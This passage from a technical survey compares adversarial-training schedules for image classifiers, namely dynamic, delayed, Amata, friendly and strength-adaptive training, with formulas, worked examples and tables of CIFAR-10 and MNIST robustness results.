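$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^0,\; g\rangle \;-\; \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

The remaining maximum is the problem that FGSM solves, and its value is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This gives

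$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

The value of c is never negative. It is zero when each pixel value either has no gradient or has already moved by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. A smaller c therefore means the attack has less room to raise the loss further, at least according to the gradient at its current position.

For the three-input linear classifier from the FGSM example, with weights (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the absolute gradient entries at the clean input add up to about 2.27, so c = 0.1 × 2.27 ≈ 0.23. After the attack has moved every input halfway to its limit, the entries add up to 2.70. The possible gain is now 0.1 × 2.70 = 0.27, and the attack has used half of it, so c = 0.27 − 0.135 = 0.135. At the FGSM point, every input has reached its limit in the right direction, so c is zero.

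Wang and colleagues checked the measure on an eight-layer network. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results by c into 20 groups, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss, and the relation was roughly linear. In individual attacks, c fell steadily over the steps, but the final losses varied widely between images.

However, the measure c uses only the gradient at one point, so it can equal zero at a minor peak in the loss while a much higher one lies elsewhere in the permitted region. It also equals zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so for a model with severe gradient masking, the unmodified image would get the same score as a perfect attack.

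Comparing c between epochs requires care because c grows in proportion to the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that c was much lower at epoch 10 of constant PGD training than at epochs 60 and 100, and took this as a sign that the model was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. Smaller gradients early in training could also make c lower, without any overfitting.

More direct support came from replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and a larger share of its training attacks late in the run had c below 0.1 (over 35%, compared with under 30%). This suggests that early training does not need strong attacks.

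### Dynamic adversarial training

Wang and colleagues turned the measure into a schedule called dynamic adversarial training. At epoch t, the attack on an image stops once c falls to a threshold:

$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

Here c_max is the starting threshold and T′ is the epoch at which the threshold reaches zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, out of 120 epochs. The threshold therefore falls to 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.1 at epoch 80.

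For each batch, the program runs PGD from a random start with at most ten steps of size ε/4. It computes c for each image during the attack and stops changing images that have reached the threshold. Early in training, many attacks can stop before they have maximized the loss. The threshold is zero during the last 20 epochs, and attacks on a real network will rarely reach exactly zero, so training becomes almost the same as constant PGD-10. PGD already computes the gradient that c requires, so computing c adds little work.

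They also proved a convergence result. Let F be the worst-case training loss and suppose that every attack reaches c ≤ δ. After T weight updates with a suitable learning rate,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2M_x^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of F, which is small when training has nearly settled. On the right, σ measures the noise from using batches, Δ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum, and M and M_x describe how quickly the gradients change. The constant μ measures how sharply the loss curves down around its peak in the permitted region. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on how close each attack comes to maximising the loss.

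The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single, well-rounded peak around each image, and deep networks may satisfy neither condition. It also gives no reason to start with weak attacks, because a smaller δ always gives a better bound. Support for the schedule therefore has to come from experiments.

### The 2019 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the two schedules with constant PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet. Their C&W test runs 30 steps of PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

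| Test images | Constant PGD | Curriculum | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.30% | 77.43% | 85.03% |
| FGSM | 56.10% | 57.17% | 63.53% |
| PGD-20 | 45.80% | 46.06% | 48.70% |
| C&W | 46.80% | 42.28% | 47.27% |

The curriculum lost almost ten points of clean accuracy, gained only 0.26 points under PGD-20, and was 4.5 points worse than constant training under C&W. It did not show the advantage of more than 20 points that Cai and colleagues had reported.

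The two tests differed in several ways. Cai and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, quantized (rounded) the inputs, and counted an image as correct only if the model withstood every attack on their list. Wang and colleagues used a wider network and reported each attack separately. They describe the curriculum as a gradual increase in PGD steps and do not mention quantization. If they left it out, their result agrees with the ablation, where the curriculum without quantization also failed to improve on constant training.

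The clean, FGSM and PGD-20 figures in the constant-training column match those that Mądry and colleagues had published, so they probably do not come from a new run alongside the other two columns. Small differences between the columns could therefore reflect details of training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, reprint the table as a baseline for friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it fools the model. They credit the numbers to Wang and colleagues, so their table is not independent confirmation.

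Dynamic training was more robust than the curriculum under all three attacks, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. It gained 7.4 points under FGSM (the weakest attack), 2.9 under PGD-20 and only 0.5 under C&W, which uses a different loss.

Wang and colleagues also trained their eight-layer network with all three methods. Dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40%. The curriculum reached 72.40% on clean images and 40.12% under PGD-20. Weaker early attacks therefore improved this small network's clean accuracy under both schedules. The robustness gain from weak early attacks shrank when Wang and colleagues trained and tested with a radius of 2/255. At that radius, the worst permitted image is easier to find, so constant training is less difficult.

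A later test with AutoAttack reversed the CIFAR-10 result. Sitawarin and colleagues stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting and compared dynamic with constant PGD training on two networks:

| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-20, constant PGD | 80.67% | 45.19% |
| PreAct-ResNet-20, dynamic | 81.83% | 42.97% |
| WideResNet-34-10, constant PGD | 86.18% | 49.72% |
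| WideResNet-34-10, dynamic | 86.72% | 45.38% |

Dynamic training gained about a point or less of clean accuracy and lost 2.2 and 4.3 points of robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. But they used the same strong evaluation for both training methods, so this is better evidence than the 2019 table. It suggests that early stopping gives constant training much of the benefit that the schedule seemed to offer.

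The schedule helped more when constant training did poorly. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, dynamic training reached 92.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.47% for constant PGD. At ε = 0.45, the constant model gave every image the same label and scored 11.22%, while the dynamic model reached 65.71%. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed did not fix constant training at radii of 0.35 or more. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse in small networks. Starting with weaker attacks appears to prevent it.

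## Beginning with clean examples and adding attacks later

Dynamic adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, attacks every image from the start but uses weaker attacks in the early epochs. Gupta and colleagues' delayed adversarial training instead uses only clean images for the first part of the run and PGD images for the rest. Omitting the early attacks tests their claim that the passes spent on them are wasted.

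### The experiment behind the delay

In the experiment behind that claim, a fully trained WideResNet classified adversarial images built against its own early weights almost as accurately as clean images. Attacks became much more damaging when they were built against weights from after the first cut in the learning rate, and the weights changed little from then on.

This test measures how well an attack on one set of weights transfers to another, and such attacks often transfer badly. In a separate test from the same paper, the robust model correctly classified 86.7% of images made by attacking a network fully trained on clean images, compared with 87.9% of clean images. Those attacks came from a finished network, so their weakness was not due to being made early in training.

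### When to switch

In the simplest version, the user chooses the switching epoch S in advance. The automatic version looks for the point where the clean training loss flattens:

1. Choose a window of W epochs and a tolerance of D per cent.
2. Train on clean images and record the training loss of each epoch.
3. After each epoch, compare its loss with the average over the previous W epochs. If the difference is within D per cent, switch.
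4. Attack every image with PGD from the next epoch onwards.

Suppose W is 5, D is 10, and the last five losses were 0.30, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, which average 0.26. A new loss of 0.23 is 11.5% below that average, so clean training continues. If the next loss is also 0.23, it is only 6.5% below the updated average of 0.246. That is less than D, so the attacks begin. Gupta and colleagues tuned W and D by experiment, so the rule has two settings to tune instead of one.

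In one experiment, a WideResNet trained for 155 epochs, with six different epochs tried for the switch from clean to adversarial examples. Switching at epoch 55, 65, 75 or 85 gave better results than constant PGD-10 training. Robust accuracy was almost zero before the switch and rose very quickly afterwards. Switching at epoch 102 or 120 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

The learning rate explains the difference. It started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150, so it was 0.01 at epoch 102 and 0.001 at epoch 120. A network with no robustness needs large weight changes, and updates this small may not produce them in the remaining epochs. Gupta and colleagues concluded that training a clean model to full convergence before switching is not feasible.

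*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) starts from a fully trained clean model and adds adversarial training with its own learning-rate schedule, called "slow start, fast decay". It reports better accuracy and robustness than existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an eighth to a tenth of the computation. When adversarial training works poorly on a model that has already converged on clean examples, the cause therefore seems to be a learning rate that is too low at the switch, rather than the convergence itself.

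### What a delayed start saves

By the counting rule, a run of N epochs that starts with S clean ones and then uses PGD-K takes

$$S + (N-S)(K+1)$$

passes per example. The published hours for the WideResNet imply a switch at about epoch 85. With N = 155, S = 85 and K = 10, the formula gives 85 + 70 × 11 = 855 passes, compared with 1,705 for constant training. This is a saving of 50%, close to the measured 47%.

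Training on clean examples for S of N epochs reduces the number of passes by a fraction S/N × K/(K + 1), where K is the number of attack steps. This fraction cannot exceed the share of clean epochs, so a run that is one-fifth clean avoids at most one-fifth of the passes, however many steps the attack takes.

Gupta and colleagues claim that their method cuts training time by a factor of up to 2.5, but their largest factor without early stopping is 1.9. The larger savings come from runs that they stopped soon after the first learning-rate cut, once the clean test loss had levelled off. They stopped constant training by the same rule, but by then it had already used attacks for 100 epochs.

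| CIFAR-10 network | Hours, constant / delayed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10 | 14.7 / 7.8 | 86.8% / 87.9% | 48.5% / 49.7% |
| WideResNet-28x10, stopped early | 10.9 / 4.1 | 87.1% / 87.9% | 49.2% / 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 / 3.7 | 75.2% / 74.4% | 41.0% / 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 5.0 / 1.8 | 73.2% / 72.2% | 42.3% / 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 73.8% / 72.8% | 37.0% / 40.4% |
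| ResNet-18, stopped early | 1.9 / 0.9 | 71.0% / 69.9% | 40.6% / 41.1% |

Delayed training requires much less computation than constant training, and its robust accuracy is about the same or better. On CIFAR-100, it matched constant training exactly under PGD-10 for both ResNets and raised clean accuracy by 2.0 to 2.4 points. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) later ran both methods on CIFAR-10 and found comparable robustness to PGD across step counts and radii. Neither comparison used AutoAttack.

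The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving. Judging by its training time, the early-stopped WideResNet had only about 30 adversarial epochs. The 40 that followed in the full run lowered its robust accuracy by 3.9 points, which looks like robust overfitting. For the ResNet-18, early stopping shrank the advantage of a delayed start from 3.4 points to 0.5. Rice and colleagues had likewise found that ordinary PGD training matched the robustness of TRADES once they stopped it at the right epoch. Their model's peak of 56.8%, also under a ten-step attack, is higher than any figure in the table, although the training setup was different.

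Training for fewer epochs also saves time. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the WideResNet schedule, constant adversarial training took 9.5 hours and delayed adversarial training took 6.8. On this schedule, the delay cut training time by 28% and raised robust accuracy by almost two points. The shorter schedule alone cut the time for constant training by 35%, with only a slight loss of accuracy under larger perturbations.

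### Amata

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Amata*, kept the early attacks but made them cheaper. Their schedule raises the number of PGD steps in a straight line over T epochs and shrinks the step size to match:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

On CIFAR-10, the number of attack steps K rises from 2 towards 10. The step size is τ/K, with τ set to 20/255, so it shrinks from 10/255 to about 2/255. The total distance the steps can cover stays at 20/255. This avoids one weakness of the 2018 curriculum, whose attacks could only just reach the perturbation limit.

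The motivation comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost. The system here is the network's weights θ, and the controls are K and α. An optimal schedule minimises

$$\Phi(\theta_{T}) + \int \gamma K_s \, ds$$

where Φ is the final loss on adversarial examples and γ is the price of an attack step. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result, gives a condition that any optimal schedule has to meet. At each moment, the chosen K and α must give the largest possible value of the expected improvement in the final loss minus the price of the steps.

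Nobody can solve this for a real network, so Ye and colleagues solved an example with one weight and one input:

$$\ell(\theta,x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}, \qquad K_t^* = \frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2 e^{-2t}+1}$$

As training moves θ towards zero, the loss curves more sharply around its peak at x = θ, and the optimal K grows. If θ starts at 2, the optimal K rises from 0.4τ to 2τ. Amata's linear schedule approximates the early part of this increase.

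The example gives weaker support than it seems to. The attack starts at x = 0, where the gradient is 2θ/(θ² + 1). With the optimal step size of (θ² + 1)/2, a single step moves x to θ, which is exactly the peak. K grows only because the schedule ties it to the shrinking step size. The penalty γ also doesn't appear in the solution, so the example doesn't show how to trade robustness against computation.

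Ye and colleagues also proved a convergence result much like the one for dynamic adversarial training, under similar assumptions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}} + 5L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta^2$$

Here L is the worst-case training loss, and only the last term differs in form from the earlier bound. They define δ as the largest distance between an attacked image and its original. Taken literally, this makes δ zero for clean training, which would imply that clean training settles on the robust objective. They presumably mean the distance between the attacked image and the worst permitted one. In that case, like the earlier bound, this one gives no reason to start with weak attacks.

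The experiments are more useful. Ye and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method on the same machine:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 94.75% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 2,100 |
| Constant PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 6,913 |
| Constant PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 |
| Dynamic | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 26,127 |
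| Amata | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 |

Amata matched constant PGD-10 in 62% of the time. The counting rule gives about 64%, since an average of six steps takes seven passes instead of eleven. The paper's headline claim of one-third to one-half of the usual time depends on stopping training once robust error reaches a target. Amata brought robust error below 55% in 3,045 seconds, while PGD-10 took 6,944.

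On Caltech256, a set of about 30,000 photographs, Amata cut training time by around 30% and reached 28.3% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 28.5% for constant PGD-20. On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues combined Amata with "free" training and reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes instead of 1,318. After full training, the combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate under PGD-50 than "free" training alone.

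The CIFAR-10 table omits the most informative comparison, constant PGD-6, which also takes seven passes per example. With a suitable step size, it might match PGD-10 too. PGD-2 is the only constant attack in the table that takes fewer passes than PGD-10, and its poor result does not show whether PGD-6 would do better.

### Letting the gradient set the pace

Amata fixes its schedule before training, whereas *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adjusts its schedule according to the model's progress. It builds on "free" training, which runs each batch through the network several times in a row and updates both the weights and the perturbation on every run. The schedule begins with one run per batch, which amounts to training without an attack, and adds a second after the first epoch. It then adds another whenever the total size of the input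 gradients rises above a threshold. As in dynamic adversarial training, the check adds little computation.

In a 50-epoch CIFAR-10 test, this schedule took 100.5 minutes and reached 84.6% accuracy on clean images and 47.8% under PGD-100. Constant PGD-7 training took 158.8 minutes and reached 80.1% and 49.0%. The schedule was therefore faster and had higher clean accuracy, but was about a point less robust. The adaptive schedule offered little benefit over single-step training from a random start in a much shorter test of 10 or 11 epochs, where it reached 43.4% under PGD-100 in 6.0 minutes and single-step training reached 43.9% in 5.6 minutes.

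### The Ignition Phase study

In June 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues brought back the clean start in *Ignition Phase*, replacing the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with clean ones. They argue that clean training first builds useful features, which adversarial training can then make robust faster than it could build them from scratch. The remaining 80 epochs used PGD-20 with a radius of 8/255.

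| Dataset | Clean, constant / delayed | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.63% / 71.33% | 41.12% / 41.79% | 36.25% / 36.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.07% / 45.85% | 19.77% / 19.32% | 16.63% / 16.23% |
| MNIST | 99.47% / 99.49% | 96.85% / 96.94% | 48.74% / 46.49% |

Clean accuracy rose by almost two points on both CIFAR datasets, while the changes under AutoAttack were small and went in both directions. In two further CIFAR-10 comparisons in the paper, the AutoAttack differences were −0.02 and +0.87 points. One of these comparisons also includes the 2018 curriculum, which had the highest clean accuracy (73.02%) and the lowest AutoAttack score (34.61%).

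All of these models are weak for their time. *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023) lists ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 81.3% clean accuracy and 47.3% under AutoAttack, about eleven points higher on both measures. One likely cause is that Wang, Liu and colleagues used standard ResNets, which are designed for large photographs and sharply shrink a 32-pixel image in their first layers. A schedule that improves a weak baseline may not improve a stronger one.

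They also varied the length of the clean phase:

| Clean epochs out of 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 40.1% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that starting with up to 30 clean epochs did no harm, but starting with 60 lowered both measures by five points. Gupta and colleagues had trained a WideResNet with a clean share of 55% without such a loss. The learning rate may again explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues kept it at its full value until epoch 100, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues lowered it smoothly from the start, to about a third of its initial value by epoch 60.

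The main comparison trains both runs for the same number of epochs, so the delayed run uses less compute. By the cost formula, the delayed run takes 20 + 80 × 21 = 1,700 passes per example and the constant run takes 2,100, a saving of 19%. The measured saving was 17%. The result therefore supports only the claim that, on these models, clean training can replace the first fifth of adversarial training without a clear loss of robustness.

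This result does not show that the clean phase helps. With the same 1,700 passes, constant adversarial training could run for 81 epochs, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to fit. If that model did equally well, the saving would come from training for less time, and the clean phase would be unnecessary. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Wang, Liu and colleagues report this comparison.

The paper's theoretical argument uses a bound on robust error that grows with the shifts in the training data from one round to the next. It suggests that clean training makes these shifts smaller inside the network. But switching from clean to attacked images is a large shift that constant adversarial training avoids, and the paper does not measure whether the smaller shifts afterwards make up for it.

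### Are early attacks wasted?

Some theory supports starting with clean examples. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a simplified network on artificial data that contains both robust features and fragile ones that an attacker can reverse. At first, adversarial training proceeds much like clean training, and the network partly learns the fragile features. Robust features dominate only once the fragile ones have grown large. Early attacks would therefore change little in this model, though real images may not divide so neatly into robust and fragile features.

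The oldest evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who in 2016 delayed the attacks in their ImageNet training by 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 iterations, out of about 150,000. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. A delay of 10,000 iterations made no significant difference to robustness, and they adopted it because many experiments could then start from the same partly trained model. Longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to four points, so the early attacks they skipped were evidently useful, even though the longest delay covered only 27% of training. The experiments used single-step attacks, so the result may not carry over to PGD.

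Research on other kinds of training also gives a reason for caution about adding attacks late. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) finds that many techniques, such as regularisation, bring little or no benefit if they start after an early "critical learning period". Adversarial training seems more forgiving, since Gupta and colleagues' models became robust when attacks were added after 85 clean epochs. But the 2025 paper does not test adversarial training, for which the critical period could be shorter or longer.

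Robust overfitting is a different possible explanation for why dropping early attacks does so little harm. A delayed start shortens the adversarial phase, and a long adversarial phase can do harm whatever attacks it uses. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.64 points. If this explanation is right, early attacks can still be useful, but the full run contains more adversarial epochs than the data can support.

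The two explanations lead to different predictions for larger datasets. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), 20 million generated images largely removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. The best model then appeared at the end of training, longer runs gave better results, and short runs left the model undertrained. In that setting, replacing adversarial epochs with clean ones should reduce robustness if delayed starts work mainly by limiting overfitting, but not if early attacks are wasted.

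## Stopping the attack once the model is fooled

Delayed training and Amata set attack strength according to the epoch, so every image in a batch is attacked at the same strength. Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, sets it separately for each image. The attack runs until the model misclassifies the image, then stops at once or after a few more steps. The attack is therefore weaker on images that the model misclassifies early, and it runs for the full number of steps on images that the model keeps classifying correctly.

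### Early-stopped PGD

The algorithm has a maximum number of steps K and a slack τ, the number of extra steps allowed after the model's first mistake. For each image:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
3. Take one PGD step and project the result back into the permitted region.
4. Repeat the check and the step until the attack stops or reaches K steps.
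5. Train on the resulting image with its correct label.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) limits the attack to min(t + τ, K) steps if the model first fails after step t and stays wrong, so the attack continues for τ more steps unless it reaches the maximum of K first.

Suppose K is 10, each step moves a pixel value by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. The model recognises a cat in the clean image and after steps 1 and 2, but outputs "dog" from step 3 onwards. The slack then decides how far the attack goes:

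| Slack τ | Steps taken | Largest possible change | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.021 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.028 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.031 (the limit) | 6 |
| 7 or more | 10 | 0.031 (the limit) | 11 |

Checking the prediction takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass for the next gradient already produces it. However, taking fewer steps shortens training only if the software drops finished images from the batch while the others continue.

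With τ = 0, an image that the model already misclassifies gets no attack. An untrained ten-class network misclassifies about nine in ten images, so the earliest updates use mostly clean images. Friendly training begins much like delayed adversarial training, but it has no set epoch for switching to adversarial examples.

### The cross-over problem

Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training on cross-over mixture, in which strong attacks push images in among clean images of another class. The model then has to give neighbouring points different labels, such as "cat" and "dog". An attack that stops just past the decision boundary should cause less mixing.

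As evidence, they trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, then plotted the outputs of its seventh layer in two dimensions. Clean images formed two separate groups. The groups mixed heavily under PGD-20 but much less under PGD-20 with τ = 0. A larger network with three classes gave similar results.

The plots only weakly support the explanation. A successful attack has to make the later layers represent a bird much like a deer, so some mixing there is unavoidable even if the images themselves don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not be visible in the input space. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the classes in benchmark datasets remain separate even after adversarial perturbation. A sufficiently flexible model could then fit both classes, although such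 a model may still be hard to find through training in practice.

### The bound on adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that some permitted change makes the model misclassify an input. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f(x),y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(x,y)$$

If any permitted image fools the model, ℓ* is the smallest loss among the images that fool it, plus a small margin ρ. Otherwise, ℓ* is the largest loss among all permitted images.

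The proof requires a loss of at least 1 on every misclassified image, which cross-entropy satisfies with logarithms to base 2. Each image that an attacker can exploit then adds at least 1 to the second term, whichever misclassified version training uses. Choosing the version with the smallest loss gives a tighter bound than choosing the one with the largest. The second term is also a valid bound by itself, and the basic algorithm trains only on that term.

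The bound does not certify a trained model. Computing ℓ* requires finding a misclassified image whenever one exists, and PGD can fail to find one. The expectation also covers all possible inputs, while training uses a finite sample, so robust overfitting remains possible.

A tighter bound does not imply a more robust model. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.48 just past the decision boundary and 0.05 at the worst permitted point. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.73 and 3.00. Friendly training uses only the first loss, so its update might correct the prediction near the boundary but leave the worst point misclassified. Danskin's theorem supports training on the worst perturbation, so it does not cover friendly training, which uses a less harmful one.

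### Why the attacks lengthen during training

As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, and more images withstand all K steps. The average number of steps therefore rises automatically. Zhang and colleagues observed this in three networks during 100 epochs of training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. The 2018 curriculum and dynamic adversarial training, by contrast, need rules for when to strengthen the attack.

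Gradient masking would also raise the count, since an attack without useful gradients runs to the limit, so a higher count does not prove that the model is robust.

The compute saved depends on how robust the model is. If half the images withstand all ten steps and the attack stops after an average of three steps on the rest, the mean is 6.5 steps, or 7.5 passes instead of 11. A less robust model would need fewer passes.

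The slack τ still needs tuning. In tests on the eight-layer network and a ResNet-18, raising τ lowered clean accuracy throughout, while robust accuracy stopped improving beyond τ = 2. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised τ on a preset schedule, so attack strength depended on the epoch as well as on the model's mistakes on each image. For the WideResNet-32-10, τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 50 and 90 of 120.

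### The WideResNet results and the training radius

Zhang and colleagues trained this network at two radii and tested both versions at 0.031, or about 8/255. The figures are medians over five runs:

| Training radius | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% | 45.31% | 46.82% |
| 16/255 | 87.00% | 65.94% | 49.86% | 49.56% | 48.65% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the friendly model's clean accuracy is two points above the 87.30% of constant PGD training in the 2019 comparison. Its accuracy under PGD-20 is only 0.33 points higher, which is less than the variation between runs, and the C&W results are almost identical. At 16/255, the friendly model beats constant training by about four points under PGD-20 and has about the same clean accuracy.

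The second result compares methods that also differ in training radius, because the constant baseline was trained at 8/255. A larger radius alone can raise robustness at the cost of clean accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports slight robustness gains for ordinary adversarial training when the radius grows by 10% or 20%. A fair comparison would tune the radius for both methods.

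Stopping the attack early may still be the reason the large radius is usable. In ResNet-18 tests, constant training produced much less robust models once the radius exceeded 0.06, just below 16/255, while friendly training kept working. But both methods did poorly under C&W at radii above 0.075, even where accuracy under PGD kept rising, so some of the apparent gain at large radii was specific to PGD.

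Both WideResNet runs used steps of 0.007, so four steps move a pixel value by at most 0.028, which is within both the 8/255 and 16/255 limits. An attack that stops by then is the same at either radius. The larger radius therefore strengthens only longer attacks, which occur on images that the model resists.

### Results under AutoAttack

RobustBench lists the friendly model at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack. TRADES, which penalises differences between clean and adversarial predictions, scores 84.92% and 53.08% with the same architecture, a WideResNet-34-10. The TRADES test used a radius of 0.031, just below 8/255. The friendly model is 0.4 points more robust and 0.4 points less accurate on clean images, effectively a tie given that the comparison uses only one model per method.

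The listed model is probably a version of TRADES. *AutoAttack*, the code repository for Croce and Hein's (2020) test, gives 54.36% as the robust accuracy that the model's creators reported. The paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the same C&W figure for TRADES with early-stopped attacks at a training radius of 16/255. If this is the listed model, the leaderboard entry shows that early stopping with a doubled training radius works about as well as ordinary TRADES, but it is not evidence about the plain method in the WideResNet-32-10 table.

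In TRADES with a perturbation limit of 8/255, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points. These runs did not include AutoAttack.

For the plain method, the best test comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with constant and early-stopped attacks, keeping the radius at 8/255 and all other settings the same. They tried three timetables for raising τ:

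| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Friendly training raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Under PGD-10, the loss was less than one point. Zhang and colleagues had tested mainly with PGD, which misses most of the loss here, when they concluded that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy.

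Sitawarin and colleagues independently proposed a similar early stop and got a more favourable result. RobustBench lists their WideResNet-34-10 at 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack. These scores are 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than their constant PGD model's with the same architecture, although the two models may have had different training settings.

### Setting the budget from the loss

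Strength-adaptive adversarial training, by Yu and colleagues, replaces the wrong prediction with a target loss. It also lets the radius grow beyond its usual limit. They argue that a fixed radius yields ever weaker attacks as the model improves, which leads to robust overfitting. Their attack looks for the mildest perturbation that reaches a minimum loss:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \ge L_{\min}$$

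The program searches upwards from a radius of zero. If the clean image's loss already meets the target, the program leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise it raises the radius by 2/255, takes up to three PGD steps, and checks the loss after each one. It repeats this until the loss reaches the target or the radius reaches a maximum.

Suppose the target loss is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the true class, and an image starts with a loss of 0.2. Three steps at radius 2/255 raise the loss to 0.5, and three more at 4/255 raise it to 0.9. The second step at 6/255 brings it to 1.6, so the attack stops after eight steps. Later in training, the same image might need a radius of 12/255 to reach the target.

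With a maximum radius of 14/255, this search puts a resistant image through seven radii and 21 steps, which takes 22 passes, twice the 11 that PGD-10 needs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that starting from zero slows training.

Training failed to converge when the target loss exceeded 2.2. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so a target near that level probably leaves the model very little to learn from.

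Yu and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately on a PreAct-ResNet-18. One version stops early on easy images and keeps the maximum radius at 8/255. The other strengthens attacks on hard images, here with a maximum of 14/255 and a target of 1.7. The first three columns show the best checkpoint of each run:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
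| Constant PGD | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% | 42.88% |
| Weaker attacks on easy images | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% | 42.77% |
| Stronger attacks on hard images | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% | 47.17% |

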